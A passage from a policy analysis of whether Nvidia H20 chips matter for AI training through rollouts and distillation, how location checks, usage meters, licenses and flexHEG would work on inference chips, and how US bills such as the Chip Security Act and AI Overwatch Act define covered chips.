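| Generating rollouts | 1.25 × 10^25 | 7,800 | 30,400 |

On these assumptions, generating the rollouts on about 30,000 H20s would reduce the number of H100s the developer needs by 22%, from 36,200 to 28,400. The saving would be larger on work where the two chips generate at similar speeds. If an H20 reached 95% of an H100's speed, as in the math tests by Yan and colleagues, the H20s would replace about 29,000 H100s, half of what the developer would otherwise need. IFP estimated in April 2025 that China had about a million H20s, so 30,000 would be roughly 3% of them.

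### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also use generated text for ordinary training, without sending weights back and forth. In distillation, a strong model writes answers and a second model learns to predict them. DeepSeek trained V3 partly this way, transferring reasoning ability from its R1 models. A developer can instead train a model on its own answers to many problems, keeping only those that pass a check.

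A single server with eight H20s could generate a million worked solutions and train a 32-billion-parameter model on them in about 54 days. At 8,000 tokens each, the solutions come to 8 billion tokens, which the server could generate in about 16 days at the speed Ant Group measured with DeepSeek-R1. Training the model on them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 38 days at 40% of the server's peak speed. Eight H100s could do the training in less than six days.

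The text would take up about 32 gigabytes, so the developer could generate it in one country and train on it in another months later. But a project this small could also use rented chips of almost any kind, or buy the answers from a company that sells access to its model. A developer would have reason to want very many H20s for distillation only if it needed trillions of tokens, and there is little public evidence of distillation at that scale.

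### Training entirely on H20s

The clearest evidence that H20s can do a whole reinforcement learning job is a test by Yan and colleagues, in which 88 H20s both generated rollouts and updated models of up to 14 billion weights. Their cost figures imply that about 70% of such a cluster has to work on updates. They also imply that training on H20s alone costs about the same per token as on H800s alone, because the H20's cheaper generation makes up for its more expensive updates.

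Pretraining has no generation stage to make up for the H20's slow arithmetic. On paper, an H100 has 6.7 times the 16-bit speed of an H20. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the gap for updates was about 8.9 times, which suggests that H20s lose some speed in practice. The researchers blame scaling problems because five H20s, which they treat as having the same theoretical power as one H800, could not match it. But five H20s have only about three-quarters of an H800's peak speed, so that comparison does not show a scaling problem.

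The table below shows what it would take to match 10,000 H100s with H20s at either ratio, assuming an H100 costs $2.00 an hour and draws up to 700 watts, and an H20 costs $0.80 an hour and draws up to 400 watts.

| | H100s | H20s at the theoretical ratio | H20s at the measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 66,900 | 89,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 1,250 | 8,360 | 11,100 |
| Power for the chips | 7 megawatts | 27 megawatts | 36 megawatts |
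| Rental cost per hour | $20,000 | $53,500 | $71,200 |

The network would also have to connect about seven to nine times as many servers, with more switches and cables and more parts that can fail. How much data it carries depends on how the developer divides the work. Each chip has less to send if each copy of the model spans more chips, but if the developer runs more copies, every copy has to exchange a full set of adjustments. A company with enough money and electricity could still pretrain on H20s, but it would have little reason to choose them if it could get other chips. At the prices Li, Nie and colleagues list, the A910X, the BI-V150 and the H800 each provide more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as an H20 at $0.80.

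IFP argues that Tencent nevertheless trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. A Tencent code repository mentions the chips in connection with training the model, but its instructions cover only fine-tuning, a much shorter stage that adjusts a model after pretraining. IFP also cites an independent analysis that reaches the same conclusion as IFP. The repository is good evidence that Tencent fine-tuned on H20s, but the claim that Tencent also used them for pretraining is an inference.

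IFP also infers that Tencent probably broke a US rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second, or half as many at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP credits an H20 with 74 trillion single-precision operations per second, so about 2,700 H20s would reach the threshold. It estimates that they would fit in about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. Training Hunyuan-Large took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which would have taken a cluster of that size four to nine months. IFP thinks Tencent more likely used a bigger cluster, since DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in less than two months.

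The four-month figure assumes that the chips ran at 90% of their peak speed, which is unrealistic. At 35%, the top of the range Denain and Wu use, the run would have taken about nine and a half months, which strengthens IFP's point. However, the 74 trillion figure is for TF32, a less precise format than full 32-bit, for which IFP lists 44 trillion. If the government counts the lower figure, the limit rises to about 4,500 H20s, which could have finished the run in under six months. Tencent probably exceeded the limit if it pretrained the model on H20s at one site within a few months, but the public evidence does not show that it did.

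IFP also argues that Chinese companies had ordered so many H20s, about 1.3 million, that they would have had to spread them over nearly 500 sites to keep each site below the limit. Some sites would therefore probably count as supercomputers under the rule, but that doesn't show that anyone planned to train models there, because a large data center that only serves customers could also meet the definition. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it cited a risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, which is weaker than a finding that a buyer had already built one.

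IFP also writes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 mostly on H800s and H20s. For V3, DeepSeek's own report gives all the training compute in H800 hours and describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Based on the theoretical performance ratio between the two chips, the same run would have needed about 13,700 H20s.

### The need for a base model and stronger chips

Skeptics can object that H20s generating rollouts are useless on their own. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, since a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. It also needs chips that can update the weights at a reasonable speed.

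The base model is the easier of the two to obtain. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on weights that Moonshot published, and Chinese developers can use the same weights or their own. But a weaker base model limits the result, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a skill that the model never shows, even with more rollouts.

A developer needs other chips for updates if it wants to avoid tying up most of its H20s, but it needs relatively few. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, one H800 could process the output of about four H20s. This makes H20s more valuable to a developer whose supply of strong chips is limited. With only 1,000 H800s, it would have to use nearly 800 to generate rollouts, leaving about 220 for updates. If it added about 3,700 H20s for generation, it could use all 1,000 H800s for updates and train on about 4.5 times as many rollouts. The gain would be smaller on tasks with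 many turns, where H20s generate more slowly.

The strong chips do not have to come from Nvidia either. The A910X has about twice the H20's 16-bit arithmetic speed and costs less to rent, so a developer could in principle update the model on chips like it and generate outputs on H20s, although software and reliability might make this harder in practice. The objection therefore applies to a company that owns only H20s, but is much weaker for Alibaba and StepFun, which have already run reinforcement learning on H20s and H800s together.

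## What each governance feature could do on an inference chip

Researchers proposed most governance features when they were mainly worried about huge training runs, in which thousands of closely linked chips do arithmetic for months. An H20 that generates text for users or for reinforcement learning may leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle, and it hardly needs to communicate with chips in other servers. Location checks and licenses that expire on a set date work equally well for training and inference. Arithmetic meters, tests that recognize training, and limits on links between chips are less useful on a chip that mostly runs inference.

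### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

In a location check, a server at a known site sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The server measures how long the exchange takes. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

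maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, has bought a chip. If a server in Singapore contacts the chip and gets a reply after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this method does not expose the data a chip is processing.

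A slow reply proves much less, because it may have taken a roundabout route or waited in a congested network. Unless the server knows how long the chip takes to sign, signing time also adds to the maximum distance, by 750 kilometers for every five milliseconds. Even small delays matter near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 0.9 milliseconds. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often can't get through data-center walls and that attackers can fake them.

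A location check takes one signature and very little data, so it works whether the chip is training or decoding. But location is weaker evidence of who benefits from an inference chip than from a training chip. A company in China can send prompts to H20s in Malaysia and get answers within seconds, and the chips would still pass every location check. It can also generate reinforcement learning rollouts there, because they require sending little data between sites. A company can rent chips abroad for pretraining too, but that requires a large cluster in one place, which a regulator is more likely to notice.

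The check is also too coarse for chips that the US government has licensed for export to China. It is accurate to within a few hundred kilometers, so it can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not an approved buyer's data center from a military laboratory in the same city.

### CSET's comparison of location methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough public assessment of location verification. CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a chip's location from its network connections all fell short on security.

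CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This is strong evidence about which method is better value, but it doesn't show that either would find many chips. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise said it is unknowable how much smuggling the checks would deter.

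CSET recommends a design in which a single organization would know where every chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip changes hands. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and inspectors would follow up suspicious results. CSET would let companies choose their own methods for a test period, after which BIS could mandate the ones that worked best.

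Inspections work best when the operator doesn't know they are coming, because an operator who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, makes the fair point in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial." *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates under $1,000,000 over several years for a system that relies purely on software. CSET's description sounds like a higher cost, but the two may cover different things. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, CSET found that a global system would need between 39 and 500 servers. Over three years, $1 million would come to about $8,500 per server per year for 39 servers, or $670 for 500. That could pay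 for renting small servers, but it leaves little for keeping a registry of chips or investigating leads.

R Street also describes CSET's analysis of where the signing should take place:

- Software signing is the cheapest option and the least secure.
- Signing in dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it can't cover chips already in use.
- Signing in firmware, the low-level code stored on the chip, is a compromise between the two, and CSET recommends it.

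The firmware option relies on a secure enclave, an isolated part of the chip that holds its keys, and not every chip under export controls has one.

R Street, which opposes the mandate, argues that connecting this enclave to a network would undermine it. But the enclave would need no network connection of its own if the server's ordinary software relayed the random number and the signed reply. R Street also worries that attackers could overload the landmark servers (those at known sites) or tamper with network delays. In a system that only reports locations, such an attack would cause missed or misleading checks, but the chips would keep running. The damage would be much greater if chips stopped working whenever a check failed.

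Smuggling is a bigger problem for stronger chips than for the H20. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Probably few of them were H20s, since US rules allowed Chinese companies to buy those for most of that time. Location checks would be more useful on H20-class chips if the US banned their sale to China outright.

### Nvidia's tool and the dispute over feasibility

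Nvidia already offers a form of location verification. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the condition of their chips across data centers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes the location function as an optional software update. It measures communication delays and uses the chip's confidential computing features, which protect data and code from the server they run on. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and open source. Customers can also use it to check cryptographically that nobody has altered their chips.

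NVIDIA will require neoclouds outside the United States to use this software for BIS audits. The software covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs when the company announced the requirement in November 2026. That is a large trial but a small part of the market, since the US government approved sales of about 879,000 chips to China alone in six months.

The requirement probably covers few H20s. Companies that buy chips for their own data centers do not have to use the tool, and heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reported that Nvidia planned the location function first for Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H20. The arrangement also lacks the independence that CSET recommends, because Nvidia supplies both the chips and the tool, and the customers under audit use the tool themselves.

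Some customers may adopt Fleet Intelligence willingly if it speeds up their licenses. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, who complained about another layer of compliance but said the company would use the tool if it helped get sales approved.

Nvidia's product casts doubt on the claim by the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act are "potentially infeasible." It is more consistent with what Representative Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia told him privately. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put this in writing, and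 Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so this account alone would be weak evidence. But independent experts told Reuters that the technology is readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contain much of it. Nvidia's own tool is even better evidence. The version of the bill that Rehman quotes would also require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The objection that location checks are infeasible is therefore weak for rough checks on recent Nvidia chips. It is stronger for chips without a secure enclave and for systems that must withstand determined attackers.

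### Counting operations, bytes and tokens

A usage meter could show a regulator how much work a chip has done. Proposed meters usually count arithmetic operations, because laws define large training runs by the number of operations they use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

An H20 can be fully occupied with decode while such a meter registers very little. Take the 8-bit model with 70 billion weights again. Serving four users at once, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes of weights in 17.5 milliseconds and produces four tokens. Each token takes 140 billion operations:

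4 × 140 billion ÷ 0.0175 seconds = 32 trillion operations per second

That is 11% of the H20's peak of 296 trillion, even with the chip reading its memory as fast as it can. The table gives the theoretical limits for other kinds of work on the same chip, ignoring the key-value cache.

| Work on one H20 | Tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic | Share of peak memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
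|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request | 57 | 3% | 100% | 2 |
| Decode, 4 requests | 229 | 11% | 100% | 8 |
| Decode, 32 requests | 1,829 | 86% | 100% | 64 |
| Decode, 128 requests | 2,114 | 100% | 29% | 256 |
| Prefill, 4,096-token prompt | 2,114 | 100% | 1% | 8,192 |

On a large fleet, the difference could keep a developer below a legal threshold. If 30,000 H20s ran this model for 90 days with four requests each, they could produce about 53 trillion tokens. Their meters would record 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold, even if the developer used all of that text to train one model. If the same chips ran at full arithmetic speed, the meters would record almost ten times as much.

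The meter's count would be accurate, since the chips performed few operations. For a model of known size, it would also be a good measure of output, because each token takes about 140 billion operations whatever the batch size. It would undercount decode only if it were used to measure how busy the chips are, or if a regulator compared it with a threshold meant for training.

A meter that counts bytes read would show that the chip was busy in the small-batch cases. But it would give the same reading for one request as for 32, although the chip produces 32 times as much text in the second case. Counting both operations and bytes would be more informative. A low ratio of operations to bytes indicates decode with small batches, while a very high one indicates prefill or training. Ratios in between are harder to interpret because they depend on the batch size and the model's design. Real prefill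 also reads more bytes than the table shows, since the chip has to move intermediate results as well as weights.

Regulators would not need new kinds of counters for this. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links. The H20, as a cut-down H100, presumably does too. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and operators can reach them through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

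Token counts come closest to what a regulator might want to know, but a chip can't count tokens directly. It multiplies matrices, and only the software running the model tracks which results become words. When eight chips share a model, each does part of the work for every token. With speculative decoding, the chips also process draft tokens that never appear in the output. A regulator could ask for the token counts that billing software already records, but it would then be trusting the operator rather than the chip. A token from a model with 7 billion weights also takes a tenth as much arithmetic as one from a model with 70 billion, and is probably worth less to a developer.

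Power meters have a similar weakness. Ansari notes that inspectors could convert a site's electricity use into an estimate of its operations. But a conversion rate based on training would greatly overestimate the arithmetic done by chips that decode in small batches.

### Telling rollouts from ordinary use

Some rules would depend on what a chip is doing. A government might, for example, allow a buyer to run chatbots on H20s but not to train models with them. It could check compliance through workload attestation, in which a trusted part of the chip records what the chip has loaded or run and signs the record. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such records could cover the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques without exposing trade secrets.

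A simpler approach is to infer the type of workload from external measurements. Ansari reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic, processor use and memory bandwidth have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The data came from cooperative computing centers, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their workloads.

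Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 clusters were training models and the classifier misclassified 5% of each group, it would flag 19 of the 20 training clusters and 49 of the other 980. Only 28% of the flagged clusters would be training models.

Separating rollouts from ordinary serving is harder than recognizing training, because both consist of prefill and decode. No one appears to have published a test of it. How often the weights change may help tell them apart. A company that serves customers may keep the same model for weeks, while chips that generate rollouts receive new weights after every training step. If the chip signed a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights each time it loaded them, a regulator could see frequent changes without learning the weights. But this would miss synthetic data and distillation, because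 one fixed model can generate all the text.

Even a perfectly secure function on the chip that generates an answer could not determine whether the answer will become training data, because that may not have been decided yet. A company can save the answers it has given to customers, score them later and train a model on them.

The chips that update the model are easier to recognize, because they do training work. If they carry meters, a regulator can learn the size of a reinforcement learning run without any information from the H20s. Updating a model on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as generating it, so the regulator can also use those meters to roughly estimate how much text the model learned from. Features on the H20s would add most when a developer updates the model on chips that have none, such as Chinese ones, because the H20s might then be the only part of the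 run that a US rule could cover. The regulator would still have to distinguish rollouts from ordinary serving.

### Limits on links between chips

A chip could also limit how many other chips it can communicate with at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which would let an outside party verify which chips are working together and, if a rule required it, cap their number.

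The limit that BIS described in 2023, one gigabyte per second between a group of 256 accelerators and the outside world, would badly slow pretraining. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 H20s, and each step covers 16 million tokens. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the arithmetic takes about 11 seconds. Each group then has to send its adjustments to the others, which at two bytes per weight means 140 gigabytes and at least 140 seconds. The chips would be idle more than 90% of the time. Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging adjustments less often, and Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to governance based on computing power.

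Rollouts would barely slow down. Sending new 8-bit weights to a group takes 70 seconds per training step, and the group's chips can keep generating with the old weights in the meantime. Returning the 82 megabytes of finished text from the earlier example of 1,024 long rollouts would take less than a tenth of a second. For a model with a trillion weights, sending the weights would take about 17 minutes, which is tolerable if a step lasts an hour.

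The limit would affect ordinary inference even less, because 256 H20s have about 24.6 terabytes of memory, far more than any current open model needs. To restrict inference, a government would have to set the limit at about eight chips, the number in one server. Their 768 gigabytes would be too little for the largest models in 8-bit form, but operators could split a model's layers between two servers. A model like Llama 3 70B passes about 16 kilobytes per token from one layer to the next. A link of one gigabyte per second could therefore carry about 61,000 tokens per second, more than three times what eight H20s could generate.

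A limit on links between chips might be useful if the government wanted to let a buyer run models but make it difficult to pretrain them. It would add little on the H20, whose low arithmetic speed already makes pretraining expensive, and more on a chip like the H200, which is good at both pretraining and running models.

### Licenses that expire

Unlike features that only report, offline licensing stops an unlicensed chip from working. The licensing authority signs a digital file that identifies a chip and sets an expiry date or a limit on the number of operations. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits. It also needs a protected clock or a counter that nobody can turn back, to stop its owner from reusing an old license.

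Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each check the license and control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use fewer than 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Because there are so many blocks, disabling a few would not unlock the chip. The drawback is that no single protective barrier surrounds them all.

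An allowance of operations works badly on an inference chip for the same reason an arithmetic meter does. An allowance that an H20 would use up in 30 days at full arithmetic speed would last about 278 days of decode with four requests at a time, and about three years with one. A license that expires on a set date avoids this problem because it works the same for decode, prefill and training, and the authority doesn't have to know what the chip is doing.

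But an expiry date alone cannot separate permitted from forbidden uses. The authority would need other evidence, such as location checks or inspections, to decide whether to renew. A mistaken refusal would also do more immediate harm on inference chips than on training chips. An interrupted training run can resume from a saved copy, but a hospital or bank that runs its services on inference chips would lose those services at once.

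The Chip Security Act would not require this. In its defense of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the exclusion of kill switches also covers geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported on his earlier plan for rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs.

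### FlexHEG

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would place a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tries to open it. This processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip. It could then prove to an outsider what the chip had done, or enforce a rule about what it may do next. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see flexHEG's main use in agreements between countries that don't trust one another.

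FlexHEG suits inference better than a fixed meter because governments could change its rules. If a limit on operations failed to capture decode, they could agree on one that also counted memory reads. Its guarantee processor might also restrict a chip to registered models, or report how often the chip's model weights change. It still could not predict whether someone will later train on the text the chip generates.

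Monitoring may also slow the chip down. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance would suffer if all traffic had to pass through the guarantee processor. Text sent to and from users takes very little bandwidth. But when eight H20s share a model, they exchange data over links of up to 900 gigabytes per second, and a guarantee processor on each chip would have to handle data at that rate.

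Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough for an agreement between rivals. Chip companies build them for less serious threats and under pressure to release products quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest using open-source components, with an international review of every design choice, or overlapping parts from rival blocs so that neither has to trust the other's work. They also want international oversight of the factories.

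### How much tampering a rule can tolerate

All these features depend on secrets or circuits inside a device that its owner controls. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the key a chip uses in location checks. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. They report up to 100% accuracy, but their tests were too small to show how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips. Ansari argues that governments can realistically aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, backed by inspections as in nuclear verification, but should not expect hardware that nobody can break.

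Rules about inference can be harder to protect than rules about pretraining. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker would have to compromise a large number of chips to evade limits on developing models, whereas a few could be enough to break rules on running or fine-tuning them. They suggest that inspectors test a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one of n compromised devices is:

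1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

For 1,000 compromised devices, this gives 63%. For eight, enough to fill a server that could run DeepSeek-R1, it gives only 0.8%.

How much a compromised server matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A single one could defeat a rule meant to stop anyone from running a particular dangerous model, but a government that wants to know how much inference capacity a rival has can tolerate many. H20-class chips matter at the frontier mainly in large numbers, so the rule best suited to them is one that still works when it misses a few chips.

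### What needs new silicon

Some of these functions could run on existing chips, though often only in a form that relies on the operator's cooperation.

| Feature | Possible with software or firmware | Needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed replies from chips that have a secure enclave | Dedicated signing hardware |
| Usage metering | Reports from the chip's existing counters | Counters that the operator cannot alter |
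| Workload attestation | Classification from power, network and memory use | Signed records that hold up against a determined cheat |
| Limits on links | Operators' own records of how they connect their chips | Links that enforce a limit |
| Expiring licenses | Checks in software that an operator might remove | Circuits that stop an unlicensed chip |
| FlexHEG | Improvised early versions on particular chips | A guarantee processor and protective enclosure |

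Ansari recommends using existing counters for domestic rules, where companies have reasons to cooperate, and enclosed designs where governments need more assurance. The enclosed designs will take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the chips in use. If companies started in December 2026, the first such chips would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A mandate that took effect in 2027 could therefore require location checks on new H20-class chips, and perhaps reports from their existing counters, but not secure metering or licensing.

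## How a rule could define the chips it covers

A mandate could require location checks on new H20-class chips by 2027, but only if its definition of a covered chip included them. The Chip Security Act, the main bill that would require such checks, defines covered chips by their export classification and probably excludes the H20. Other bills define covered chips by memory bandwidth and include the H20, but they control who may buy a chip and don't require features on it.

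### The Chip Security Act's definition

Huizenga's June 2026 text covers products under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and "related .z" classifications, and "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items." The .z entries are for chips and computers that meet the performance thresholds of 3A090 or 4A090 but that BIS classifies under another heading, often because they encrypt data. The H20 narrowly misses those thresholds, so none of the listed classifications includes it. The April 2025 letter did not change the H20's classification, so it doesn't bring the chip under the bill either.

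The remaining phrase, about similar items, could reasonably be read to include the H20, which is a cut-down H100 with the same link speed, the same software and slightly faster memory. The two chips are close to functionally equivalent for generating text for a few users at a time, but far from equivalent for training.

The history of the wording also gives this argument some support. Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), applied the words "substantially similar" to classification numbers. A chip below the thresholds was covered only if BIS had put it in a category similar to 3A090. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from two months later, also defined chips by classification number. Huizenga's text applies "substantially similar" to the items themselves, which gives officials more discretion over which chips to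 cover.

The argument against including the H20 is stronger. BIS chose exact thresholds, and if a chip just below them counted as substantially similar, exporters could not tell where coverage ended. Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind. The listed chips and computers are of the same kind in that they all meet the thresholds of 3A090 or 4A090.

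A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), uses almost the same phrase and gives products under 5A002.z as an example, which suggests its drafters meant equally powerful products with a different classification. The bill's separate memory bandwidth test is weak evidence that the phrase does not cover the H20. The test would be unnecessary for the H20 if the phrase already covered it, but the bill also repeats the arithmetic thresholds of 3A090, so its drafters were willing to cover the same chip twice.

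The H20 is therefore probably outside the Chip Security Act, though BIS could decide otherwise. Nvidia would have trouble challenging such a decision in court, because Huizenga's text applies a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review.

The bill also requires the Secretary of Commerce to "routinely modify" the definition of a covered product, but only to limit it to products designed or marketed for data centers. The Secretary could use this power to remove a gaming card but not to add the H20. The bill separately excludes central processing units, network switch chips and any chip located in the United States.

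The Secretary can add chips indirectly, because BIS writes 3A090. If BIS added a memory bandwidth threshold to 3A090, the Chip Security Act would automatically cover every data-center chip that met it. But 3A090 also carries license requirements for China and many other countries. BIS would have to create an exception if it wanted governance features on H20-class chips without restricting their sale.

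### The bill's progress

The Chip Security Act is not law as of December 5, 2026. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March and says Congress is negotiating the act as part of the annual defense bill, with final text expected in December. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

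*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defense bill, was set to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee responsible for export controls, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Scott's support and the agreement among congressional leaders that Faisal reported make passage likely but not certain.

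If the President signs the bill at the end of December 2026, Huizenga's text would give the Secretary until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress. A proposed rule would be due by late September and a final rule by the end of December 2027. Cotton's original bill allowed only 180 days and required every covered chip to have location verification before export.

BIS would probably have to decide what counts as a similar item while it writes these rules, and it would have few people to do it. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version of the bill to create work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Those employees would also have to finalize regulations, process license applications and identify unlicensed exporters. A numerical threshold would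 leave them with fewer chips to judge individually.

### Bills that measure memory bandwidth

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren offered the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have made chip companies fill outstanding American orders before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in a package of noncontroversial amendments in October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025), but Congress left it out of the final law.

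The GAIN AI Act covered a chip that met any of these bandwidth tests, even if it had little arithmetic power:

- Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- Bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- A total of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two together

The third test limits how close a chip can come to the thresholds of both other tests. Without it, a manufacturer could sell a chip with 1,399 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,099 of link bandwidth. The H20, with 4,000 and 900, meets the first and third tests by a wide margin.

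These thresholds may come from the April 2025 letter to Nvidia. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after the letter, had 1,398 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, just below the 1,400 limit the letter had introduced. Manufacturers evidently design as closely to bandwidth limits as to arithmetic limits. But staying below this limit slows decoding. For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model, the maximum would be 20 tokens per second instead of the H20's 57.

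In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would block exports of chips above its limits to China and other adversaries for 30 months. Its bandwidth limits are 4,100 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links and 5,000 for the two combined. The H20 is just below all three, at 4,000, 900 and 4,900. The limits seem to have been set to allow the H20 and block anything better. They would block the later version of the H20, which has the same arithmetic speed as the original but 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

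The AI Overwatch Act, introduced as S. 4456 in April 2026, returns to the three lower limits of the GAIN AI Act. It divides chips into two groups, one of which, "covered" chips, would need an export license for China and other countries of concern. Bandwidth alone can put a chip in this group. The bill would cancel existing licenses for these chips and stop BIS from issuing new ones until two weeks after the government sends Congress a national AI strategy. After that, BIS would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice of each license and certify, among other things, that the buyer will not help the Chinese military.

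"Restricted" chips face stricter treatment. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, is also restricted if it meets any of the 3A090 arithmetic tests. Bandwidth is not a criterion. Representative Brian Mast's (2026) amendment to the House defense bill uses the same definitions and would require BIS to refuse every license for a restricted chip.

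If Nvidia released a new chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and twice its memory bandwidth, the AI Overwatch Act would cover the chip but not restrict it, so BIS could still license sales to China. The same would be true of the H200, whose TPP and performance density are below the limits for older chips.

Other parts of these proposals also measure only arithmetic performance. Mast's amendment would exempt trusted American companies from some license requirements outside China if they kept at least half of their covered chips' total TPP in the United States. A company with 100,000 H100s at home could install about 668,000 H20s abroad, with eight times the combined memory bandwidth of its American chips. The bill would cover the H20 because of its bandwidth, but the limit on foreign installations would count only its arithmetic performance.

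If Congress includes both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the defense bill, the bill will contain two definitions of a covered chip. A company in Malaysia could buy H20-class chips without a US license or a location check. Moving them to China would be illegal without a license, but BIS would have no routine way to find out. The simplest fix would be to use the AI Overwatch Act's definition in both bills.

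### The January 2026 export rule

BIS used memory bandwidth in a published rule in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China. Chips under 3A090 became eligible for case-by-case review if they had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

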